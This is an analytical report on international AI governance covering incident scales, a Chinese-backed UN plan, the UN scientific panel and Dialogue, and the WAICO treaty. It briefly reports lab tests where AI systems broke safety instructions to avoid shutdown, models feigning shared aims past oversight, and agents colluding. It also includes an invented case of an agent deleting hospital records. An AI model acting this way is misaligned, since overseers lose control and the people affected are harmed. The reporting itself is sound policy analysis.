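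An AI scale would have to cover many more kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used five levels and ten types of damage, from deaths and power failures to lost privacy. Its top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Gomez and colleagues found a weakness in a similar scale when they tested ten cases against criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The scale had no way to add up harms of different types. Two cases, a mass of non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, although regulators treated them as severe.

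Governments would also have to agree on what they are rating. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that one database counts alleged harm and near misses, while another also includes events that could cause harm. The World Internet Conference drafters report that AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compiles these figures from news stories, so part of the rise may reflect growing press interest.

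### Emergencies and disputes

If a catastrophe threatened, a joint response mechanism would let countries quickly suspend risky experiments, stop the use of a model or freeze the money behind it. The plan cites the emergency committees of the World Health Organization, groups of experts who advise its director-general on whether an outbreak is an international emergency and what countries should do about it. States have a legal duty to report such outbreaks, but the recommendations that follow are only advice. The plan therefore uses an advisory body as the model for a mechanism meant to halt the work of some of the world's richest companies.

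The plan offers mediation and binding arbitration to governments, companies, researchers and the public. Its main model is the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a panel rules on complaints and the winner may impose trade penalties if the loser does not comply. It also lists the York–Antwerp Rules, under which shipowners and cargo owners share certain losses at sea. The plan praises the trade system as efficient and binding, but the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that lost could then avoid a final ruling by filing an appeal that nobody could hear. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so a patient or a hospital would need a new procedure.

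### Duties graded by capacity

The plan would assign each country duties based on its level of development, its technology and the strength of its institutions. This idea comes from climate law, where it is called "common but differentiated responsibilities". All countries have a duty to protect the climate, but those that caused more of the problem or can do more about it have heavier duties. The 1992 UN climate convention therefore assigned the lead role to developed countries, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits only for them.

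The plan would assign risk assessment to the leading developers and give affected parties a right of supervision, but it does not list duties for each country. The table gives one invented list that would fit the principle.

| Type of country | Duties | Rights and help |
|---|---|---|
| Home of a frontier developer | Require tests before release, report serious incidents within a day, admit outside reviewers, pay into a common fund | A large say in technical rules |
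| Middle power without a frontier developer | Supervise AI in its hospitals, banks and power grid, run some of the joint tests, lend experts in a crisis | Access to test results |
| Least-developed country | Name an office that other governments can reach at any hour, pass on reports of incidents | Free tools, training, emergency help, and a right to question developers whose models affect it |

Climate policy can give the poorest countries light duties because they emit little. Light duties are riskier for AI. The drafters warn of a "barrel effect", in which a gap in one country's rules can become a risk for everyone, just as a barrel's shortest stave limits how much water it can hold. If light duties let a developer skip tests by moving to a poor country, the principle would defeat its purpose. A sensible version would apply the heavy duties to frontier models wherever their developers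 go, and vary only what each state has to do and pay.

Someone also has to decide which countries take on heavier duties. The climate convention used fixed lists, and China was not among the countries with heavier duties, although it later became the largest emitter. This was one reason the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the strict division and lets each country set its own target. In AI, China would have light duties if they were based on level of development and heavy ones if they were based on technology. The plan lists both criteria without saying which comes first, and the United States would probably not accept a scheme that left this open.

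### Who meets when

Under what the drafters call tiered dialogue, who discusses a risk depends on how serious it is. Technical experts would deal with routine risks. If a risk falls within one field, such as aviation or medicine, that field's professional organizations would join them. National representatives and, if necessary, heads of government would discuss the most serious risks. The UN's scientific panel on AI would help to identify and classify risks and give early warning.

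This lets experts keep working when relations between leaders are bad, and it saves leaders from spending time on small faults. But it also makes classification political, because a government that hosts the developer in question would have an incentive to argue that a risk is routine. Risks that are hard to recognize would tend to be classified too low at first. Military risks lie outside the panel's mandate.

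### An invented incident

Suppose a company in country A sells an AI agent that manages computer networks. A customer runs it on rented servers in country C and tells it to free up storage. The agent finds a password to the systems of thirty hospitals in country B, mistakes their patient records for unneeded files and deletes them. The hospitals cancel operations, and four patients die.

Staff in B see only that their systems have failed. The server operator in C has the record of where the commands came from, and the company in A may have the record of what the agent was doing. Under the plan, the company would have to share information about risks, and B would alert the warning network. But the plan sets no deadline, and no penalty for a company that keeps quiet hoping nobody will trace the deletion to its product.

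The three governments must then rate the incident. On the nuclear scale, the country where an accident happens decides its rating, but this one happened in three countries. B will want a high rating and A a low one. Four deaths are far below the thresholds in California's law, which Gomez and colleagues give as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Under their own criteria, a developer's loss of control is enough for an international response, whatever the harm. The company will say that it never lost control and that the agent followed a careless instruction. The plan has no procedure for settling the dispute.

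The rating also determines who meets. If the agent runs only on these servers, engineers and health officials can handle it. If thousands of firms in forty countries use the agent, the plan seems to call for a meeting of ministers or heads of government, which will take days to arrange while the agent keeps running.

To stop the agent, A can order the company to switch it off, unless it runs on an open-weight model that the customer has copied. C can have the servers disconnected. B can only disconnect its own hospitals. If C hesitates because its banks use the same servers, nobody can force it to act. The proposed UN platform would have a mandate from the General Assembly, but Assembly resolutions cannot compel a member to shut down a data centre. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but a permanent member can veto them, and A or C may well be one.

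B now needs engineers, spare equipment and perhaps field hospitals. The plan cites a convention under which states can ask for help after a nuclear accident, but it sets up no emergency fund and does not specify whether A, C, the company or the helpers would pay.

Finally, B wants evidence and redress. It needs records from both other countries, and the plan's template for sharing them is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which China had not joined when the report came out. The new arbitration procedure could hear the case, but the plan has no rule for dividing the blame between the developer, the customer and the server operator. If A's company ignored the ruling, the main sanction would be a regular assessment of how well each country keeps its commitments, which is meant to affect its international reputation. Reputation may matter a good deal to a middle power that wants foreign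 investment, but probably less to a country that builds models everyone else needs.

### Whether the UN is the natural centre

The plan's case for the UN rests on its membership of nearly 200 states, including countries absent from every other AI initiative. The UN Charter also gives it a legitimacy that no group of rich countries has, and it already has agencies for AI ethics and technical standards. This is a strong argument about who should help write the rules, because victims of an incident like the one in B would otherwise depend on decisions made by governments with no obligation to them.

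The plan's argument is weaker on who can carry out the rules. The plan concedes that global negotiations are too slow for AI, and that the UN's work on AI is scattered among agencies that coordinate poorly. The UN owns no frontier models, and few people at its agencies have built one. Most of the computing power and companies are in the United States, so a system without American support would have authority over only a small part of what it was meant to govern.

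China is also building institutions outside the UN. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Zeng (2026), in *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management*, welcomes it as a platform for building consensus and faults most existing intergovernmental AI bodies for not supporting the UN's central role. He evidently sees no conflict between the new organization and that role. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, however, observe that the UN's forum is making progress while China aims to build an alternative structure. If even a government that wants the UN at the centre founds another body, the UN is more likely to become a forum for all countries than the body that makes decisions.

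### Whether export controls undermine cooperation

The drafters blame export controls and technology blockades for much of the distrust between countries. They argue that these measures have not stopped AI from spreading, may harm the countries that adopt them, and have politicized the channels through which states could warn each other. China's government takes a similar position. KBC's *Chinese Premier calls for people-centred internet development and global digital cooperation* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang opposed "digital iron curtains" and overusing national security to justify restrictions at the conference's 2026 summit.

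The evidence in the report is thin. To support its claim that export controls fail and backfire, it cites a commentary from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, on one rule for exporting AI chips. The US government had already decided to rescind that rule by the time the report appeared. Controls had also not ruled out all cooperation. Xi and Biden made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons two years after the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

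Supporters of controls can point to the nuclear bargain, which depended on suppliers who could withhold their technology. If anyone could buy unlimited AI chips, governments would have less reason to accept safety rules to get them. Controls also slow a rival's military use of AI, which matters to a government that does not trust the rival's promises.

The position behind the plan still has some merit. A country cut off from chips has good reason to make its own and conceal how many it has, which would make any later agreement harder to check. The objection is to one country deciding alone, not to controls as such. The plan includes joint management of computing power, data, algorithms and chips, tracking of what AI is finally used for, and limits on the spread of technology in an emergency. But it does not specify who would refuse chips to a country that broke the joint rules, and unless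 somebody did, those rules would restrain only the countries that chose to follow them.

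## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The United Nations already has two bodies devoted to AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss AI. Neither can make binding rules, and neither is the decision-making centre that the World Internet Conference plan calls for.

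### From an advisory report to a resolution

Secretary-General Guterres asked experts for advice, and their 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended an international scientific panel. Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the present panel a direct product of that recommendation. The General Assembly decided to create both the panel and the dialogue in September 2024, when it adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology.

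Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, describes how governments then argued over the details in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026. His bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a bigger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Governments widely agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. They also distrusted the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and donors, and wanted them to provide only administrative help. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they settled for a vague text.

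Negotiators tightened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from June 2025, mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. The next draft added that the resolution did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. The final version also limits the activities of both the panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, and no country asked for a vote.

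### What the resolution gives and withholds

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to produce one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel can add shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. The annual report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe what happens when companies test their own models but is not supposed to tell governments to ban the practice. The panel works from existing research. The resolution gives it no right to test models, enter laboratories or demand companies' data, so it depends on what others publish or volunteer.

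The Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York. Its topics include safe AI, gaps in capacity, human rights, human oversight, open-source software and ways to make countries' rules compatible. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, draft a summary of each meeting. The resolution does not ask governments to approve the summary, and it creates no obligations for them.

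The 2027 meeting might produce a firmer result. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Even if they succeed, the result would inform further talks and would not be a treaty.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI interprets the military exclusion as covering the malicious use of chemical and biological technology insofar as that use concerns the military domain. Oddly, this means the panel could study a terrorist group's use of a model to help design a pathogen, but not an army's use of the same model for the same purpose.

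Both bodies also have limited money and time. The UN supports them from existing resources, and any additional funding must come from voluntary contributions, which must be made public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the panel's first report. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the two bodies during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Tabassi and colleagues place the review of the Compact in May 2027, alongside the second Dialogue, but that date falls in the 81st session. At a discussion they organized in July 2026, participants noted that the panel has a three-year term, while only one more meeting of the Dialogue is certain.

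### Forty members and a recorded vote

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then proposed a single list to the Assembly. No country or employer could have more than two members, and UN staff could not serve. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, chair the panel.

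Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. They must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and throughout their term. The resolution does not require these disclosures to be published, though it does require donors' gifts to be made public. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay independent of companies, because four of its members work mainly for big American technology firms. But a panel without such members would know less about how companies build frontier models, because those companies publish only part of what they know.

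The panel is also less separate from the UN than governments wanted. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on many agencies. According to the panel's report, that office coordinates the secretariat, though staff from several other agencies served as rapporteurs. As a safeguard, the people who help draft and edit the text are accountable to the panel for its content.

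On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the whole list of panel members for three years by 117 votes to 2, according to UN Press' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had insisted on a recorded vote, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The other 72 of the UN's 193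 members did not vote.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* less than four months later, on 1 July. In that time it held one three-day meeting in person, in Madrid, and more than 60 online. It ran no experiments. The report cites 386 sources, including academic papers, company documents and news stories. Members say it reflects a broad consensus, but that none of them has to endorse every point. They left wider consultation with outside experts for later.

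The report has chapters on seven domains. The table gives one finding from each.

| Domain | Example of a finding |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Methods of evaluation are not keeping up with AI agents |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | In a Turkish trial, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in maths practice but underperformed in a later test |
| Economic implications | Forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity over ten years start below 1%, while one full-automation scenario has output rising tenfold |
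| Security, systems and the environment | AI is developing faster than people can reduce its risks |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims by AI persuaded people as well as true ones did |
| Flourishing, autonomy and child safety | At least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, well ahead of evidence that this is safe |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but hardly anyone measures whether they work |

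In its security findings, the panel reports that the companies that build frontier models also design most of the safety tests for them. Government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The companies also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and no outsider verifies those thresholds. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard.

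On cyberattacks, the panel cites the CyberGym test, in which an AI agent tries to reproduce known flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The developers of the newest models have restricted them to selected organizations. On biological weapons, the panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

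The panel also expects the risk of losing control to grow as people give AI agents more freedom. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. These tests show that the behaviour is possible but don't measure how common it would be in ordinary use. Existing oversight does not reliably catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Groups of agents may also collude or come into conflict in ways that tests of a single agent would miss. Some forecasters think progress will speed up further as developers use AI to write code, which would leave less time to solve these problems.

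### Evidence that may come too late

The panel's main warning is that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but clear evidence may arrive too late to prevent the harm. Acting early may restrict something harmless or useful, while waiting may allow irreversible damage. The panel calls this the evidence dilemma and credits it to the International AI Safety Report, an earlier assessment of which Bengio is also the lead author.

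The report cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, the tasks will become three to eight times as long from one annual report to the next. A government that takes two years to pass a law based on the 2026 report would then be regulating systems that can handle tasks at least ten times as long as those the panel studied.

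The panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. It recommends no policy, but describes ways to get evidence sooner: tests in realistic software environments, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. How much caution is reasonable in the meantime would remain a political judgment.

Tabassi and colleagues report that Bengio and Ressa declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. Guterres was less restrained at the launch, saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The report itself comes close to making recommendations in places. It describes AI agents as a change that "demands action" and calls a UN platform a promising option for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. It also suggests that Guterres's proposed global AI fund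 may help. These remarks are mild, but a government that suspects the UN of seeking a larger role could quote them.

### Countries that cannot check for themselves

Most governments lack the experts to test the panel's conclusions against a frontier model. The panel says these governments depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

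Training more experts would solve only part of the problem. Some of the most promising tests look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. Open-weight models are easier to examine, but an outside evaluator can run these tests on a closed model only if its developer grants access to its internals. A small country with excellent computer scientists might therefore still have to rely on the developer's own claims.

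The panel suggests national or regional safety institutes, temporary postings of technical experts to regulators, and tests adapted to local languages and uses. Countries might have to pool data, money, computing power and staff to develop their own AI. The panel itself gives every government the same summary of the evidence. A ministry can use the summary to ask suppliers better questions, but cannot determine from it whether a particular model is safe to use in its hospitals.

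### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The European Union's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. By any of these counts, the Dialogue drew far more governments than earlier meetings on AI.

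The organizers had collected opinions for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tabassi and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, institutions and infrastructure) first. Most other groups put safety first. The two aims overlap, since a country without experts cannot check a model's safety, but they compete for money and time on a two-day agenda. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on the commitments governments had already made.

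Guterres called for a global governance system, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and a pledge on child safety. He also repeated his appeal for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the resolution excludes from the Dialogue. The European Union stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

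The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
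- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The co-chairs could probably call this convergence because few governments would object to any of it. The four points include no target, deadline or sum of money, and they do not settle whether safety or capacity should come first. According to IT-Online, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, had hoped before the meeting for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. The result was more modest. Participants in the discussion that Tabassi and colleagues organized were broadly positive, and some saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance.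 Others found the talks abstract and thought a coming change of leadership at the UN made the next steps uncertain.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president named the Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, who will also lead the consultations on common understandings. The panel's next annual report is due for the May meeting. The panel also plans thematic briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether existing governance instruments work.

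### Three views of the UN's role

Many developing countries want a universal forum because they had no seat in most earlier ones. In February 2026, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and asked for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries fair inclusion in shaping AI governance. These countries cite their exposure to risk as well as fairness. The Dialogue lets them raise harm from foreign AI in public, but it does not give them computing power or influence over the companies that make it, which is presumably why they keep asking for money and training.

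The United States rejects the whole approach and spoke against it in the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's ceremonial launch in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN that week that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and warned that bureaucracy would hold back adoption. The United States also objects to UN control of military AI, which resolution 79/325 leaves out. In a statement on military AI, it called attempts to control AI through the UN counterproductive.

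Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can exercise central control, and the United States let the resolution pass without a vote in 2025. Its objection makes more sense as a worry about later steps. A summary can become a common understanding, which governments may then cite when they write binding rules that affect American companies. This has not happened so far. But the lack of American support limits the UN's influence over frontier AI, as it would under the World Internet Conference plan.

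China takes nearly the opposite position. *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025) calls the two bodies important platforms and a significant step forward. China also wants all countries to participate, make decisions and benefit equally, according to its foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). In the February debate, it asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Supporting the UN earns China goodwill among developing countries and has few downsides for it, since neither body can inspect a Chinese developer.

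Some smaller countries work with both the UN and the United States on AI. Costa Rica and Spain guided the resolution through the General Assembly, and El Salvador provided a co-chair in Geneva. In June 2026, Costa Rica and El Salvador also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and other AI inputs.

### Science, politics and the climate panel

Oweke's main concern is the tension between a scientific panel's independence and its usefulness to governments. Nobody will believe the scientists unless they are free to report unwelcome findings, but governments will ignore the panel unless they feel it answers their questions. He thinks the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity meet both needs through elaborate procedures. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists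 assess the evidence and write the reports. The AI panel has no comparable body of member states, and the resolution leaves its working methods almost entirely open.

The climate panel's record partly supports him. Its first report, in 1990, helped prepare the way for the UN climate convention two years later. Because governments approve each line of its summaries, they find it hard to dispute the science afterward. But approval can also weaken the summaries. In 2014 governments removed from one summary the figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, although the scientists kept them in the full report. Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. Agreement on the science also has not guaranteed action, since global emissions are still well above their 1990 level.

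The AI panel could not simply copy this model, because a climate assessment takes six to seven years. Even at the slower of the two rates above, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. An annual report is a sensible response, but it leaves less time for review. The preliminary report has at least one small error of the kind that reviewers catch. Its summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, but the underlying chapter gives 1940 and specifies that the figure covers only the United States. Longer review does not guarantee accuracy, however. In 2007 the climate panel wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and it acknowledged the mistake only in 2010.

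A bigger weakness is that readers cannot easily tell how sure the AI panel is of its findings. The climate panel rates its confidence in its main findings, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The AI panel's preliminary report lists several gaps in the evidence but gives no such ratings. Its members also need not endorse every point, and it is hard to tell from the text which points they dispute.

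The panel could correct this without permission from governments. In February 2026 the United Kingdom asked the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. Requiring governments to approve its findings would be a larger change and would need a new General Assembly decision. If approval required consensus, as it does for climate reports, the United States could hold up the findings of a panel that it voted against.

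## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

Nine days after the first UN Dialogue ended in Geneva, 29 countries signed a treaty to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its members are governments, unlike those of the World Internet Conference. It operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, although Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing.

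### From an initiative to a treaty

China set out the ideas behind WAICO in October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. One is respect for each country's sovereignty over how it uses AI, and the other is that AI should be a global public good, developed under the UN framework to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The initiative also supported talks within the UN about an institution to govern AI, so a separate organization in Shanghai was not the obvious next step.

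Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and policy forum in Shanghai. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* reports that he called on countries to coordinate on both development and security. Deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said the organization would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

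China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference. Most of its thirteen points concern innovation, infrastructure, data, standards and help for developing countries. Its point on safety proposes risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and sharing information about threats. These measures would be useful for risk sharing if WAICO made them duties.

China then looked for partners. Interfax reported that Vladimir Putin backed the proposal in talks with Xi in February 2026. In June, the Chinese government said it was speeding up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reported that no country had formally announced it would join until the signing on 16 July. Kazakhstan had come close by putting the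 draft agreement online for public comment until 15 July, according to the news site Zakon.kz.

### What the agreement contains

Russia's foreign ministry is among those that have published the agreement, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation on AI and to keep its development beneficial, safe and fair. According to Kazakhstan's summary of the draft, these aims cover only civilian purposes, so WAICO would leave out military AI, as the UN panel and Dialogue do.

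Article 5 creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat (Magliveras, 2026). The Council makes decisions and the Secretariat carries them out. The Council may also set up working groups and subsidiary bodies. Any state can join, and the Council may admit non-member states and other intergovernmental organizations as observers.

SESEC lists three priorities for the organization's work:

- **Capacity-building.** Members are to exchange policies, train people and do joint research, so that developing countries can obtain and use AI.
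- **Matching supply and demand.** WAICO is meant to connect countries that need AI products with those that offer them, and to encourage joint open-source projects.
- **Support for the UN.** It is to help carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals.

Members also want WAICO to more closely align technical standards and make AI products from different countries work together. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, an association of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists both among WAICO's main functions. Belarus's Ministry of Communications and Informatization includes "jointly managing risks" among the goals in *The Republic of Belarus became a co-founder*.

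None of these accounts mentions a duty to test models, report incidents, admit inspectors or give other members access to technology. Governments wrote some of the accounts and had good reason to publicize such a duty, particularly one that gave them access to Chinese technology, so the agreement probably contains none. The accounts also give no voting rule or budget. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, the China analyst Veronika Blablová wrote in August that little was known about how the organization functioned or was funded.

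If the Council requires consensus, China can block any safety standard that would burden its own developers, and so can every other member. If the Council votes by majority, the members that only use AI could outvote China, the member that builds most of it, but they would still depend on China to apply the standards they passed.

If an AI agent built on a Chinese open-weight model disabled several hospitals in Kenya, Kenya could raise the matter in the Council, because both countries signed the agreement. The Council could then set up a working group. But the agreement apparently would not require China to warn Kenya about a known fault, obtain the developer's records or help pay for the damage. Kenya may value having a place to complain, but the agreement would otherwise give it little that it could not get by contacting the Chinese government directly.

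A post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog proposes a far stronger WAICO, with authority to harmonize safety standards, monitor members' compliance and help transfer technology to them. The post compares the need for such an institution with the need that led to the IAEA. The organization that governments founded is also concerned with standards and technology, but no published account describes it as having monitoring powers.

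### From signature to operation

By signing a treaty, a government usually shows that it intends to join, but it must then ratify or accept the treaty under its own law before it is bound. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, Xinhua reported. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to do so, according to the business outlet Yicai.

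Russia followed within two weeks. Vesti reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and instructed the foreign ministry to notify China. As the depositary, China keeps the official record of who has joined.

It is less clear whether the treaty is in force. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the treaty takes effect, but gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance.

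WAICO had hardly begun to operate by then. After the summer signings, SESEC wrote that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. In November, Guo spoke of making the organization operational as a future task, and the state newspaper Economic Daily described China's ratification as part of the preparations for setting it up. Neither announced a secretary-general or a date for the Council's first meeting.

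### Who signed and who did not

Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The table combines them with the original 29, which the Russian news agency RIA Novosti listed.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
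| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

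That makes 37. By November Guo was counting 38 founding members.

The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have not signed, and neither has any member of the European Union. The non-signatories also include Taiwan and the Netherlands, on which the supply of leading AI chips depends, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are spending heavily on AI.

China is the only WAICO member with companies near the frontier, though Russia has language models of its own. A safety rule that every member obeyed would cover the Chinese frontier developers but none of the American ones. The rule would still be worth having, because Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models.

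SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half the world's population. Ordinary population figures give about 40%, and China accounts for more than two fifths of those people. The organization represents an important part of the Global South, but many of its largest countries, including India, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico and Egypt, have so far stayed out. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that, according to a Chinese official, Beijing plans to expand the membership vastly, mostly by adding more developing countries.

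### What Xi offered

Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference the day after the signing. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), he promised that China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over the next five years. China would also set up centres for applying AI with regional groupings such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and promote the use of Mazu, its AI-based warning system for dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

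The 5,000 places amount to 1,000 a year. If China divided them evenly among the 134 countries in the developing world's main UN bloc, each would get seven or eight a year. That could matter a lot to a ministry in Lesotho with no AI specialists, but very little to Indonesia or Brazil. The value also depends on the courses, since a place could be in a two-week seminar or a master's degree program. China made these promises itself, and they are not obligations under the WAICO agreement.

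On security, Xi called for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems, and said China would keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Chatham House says human control is central to China's position, which opposes letting models train themselves until they escape human direction. It adds that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. A requirement that officials be able to switch off a model protects people if the model behaves dangerously, but it also lets officials suppress output they dislike.

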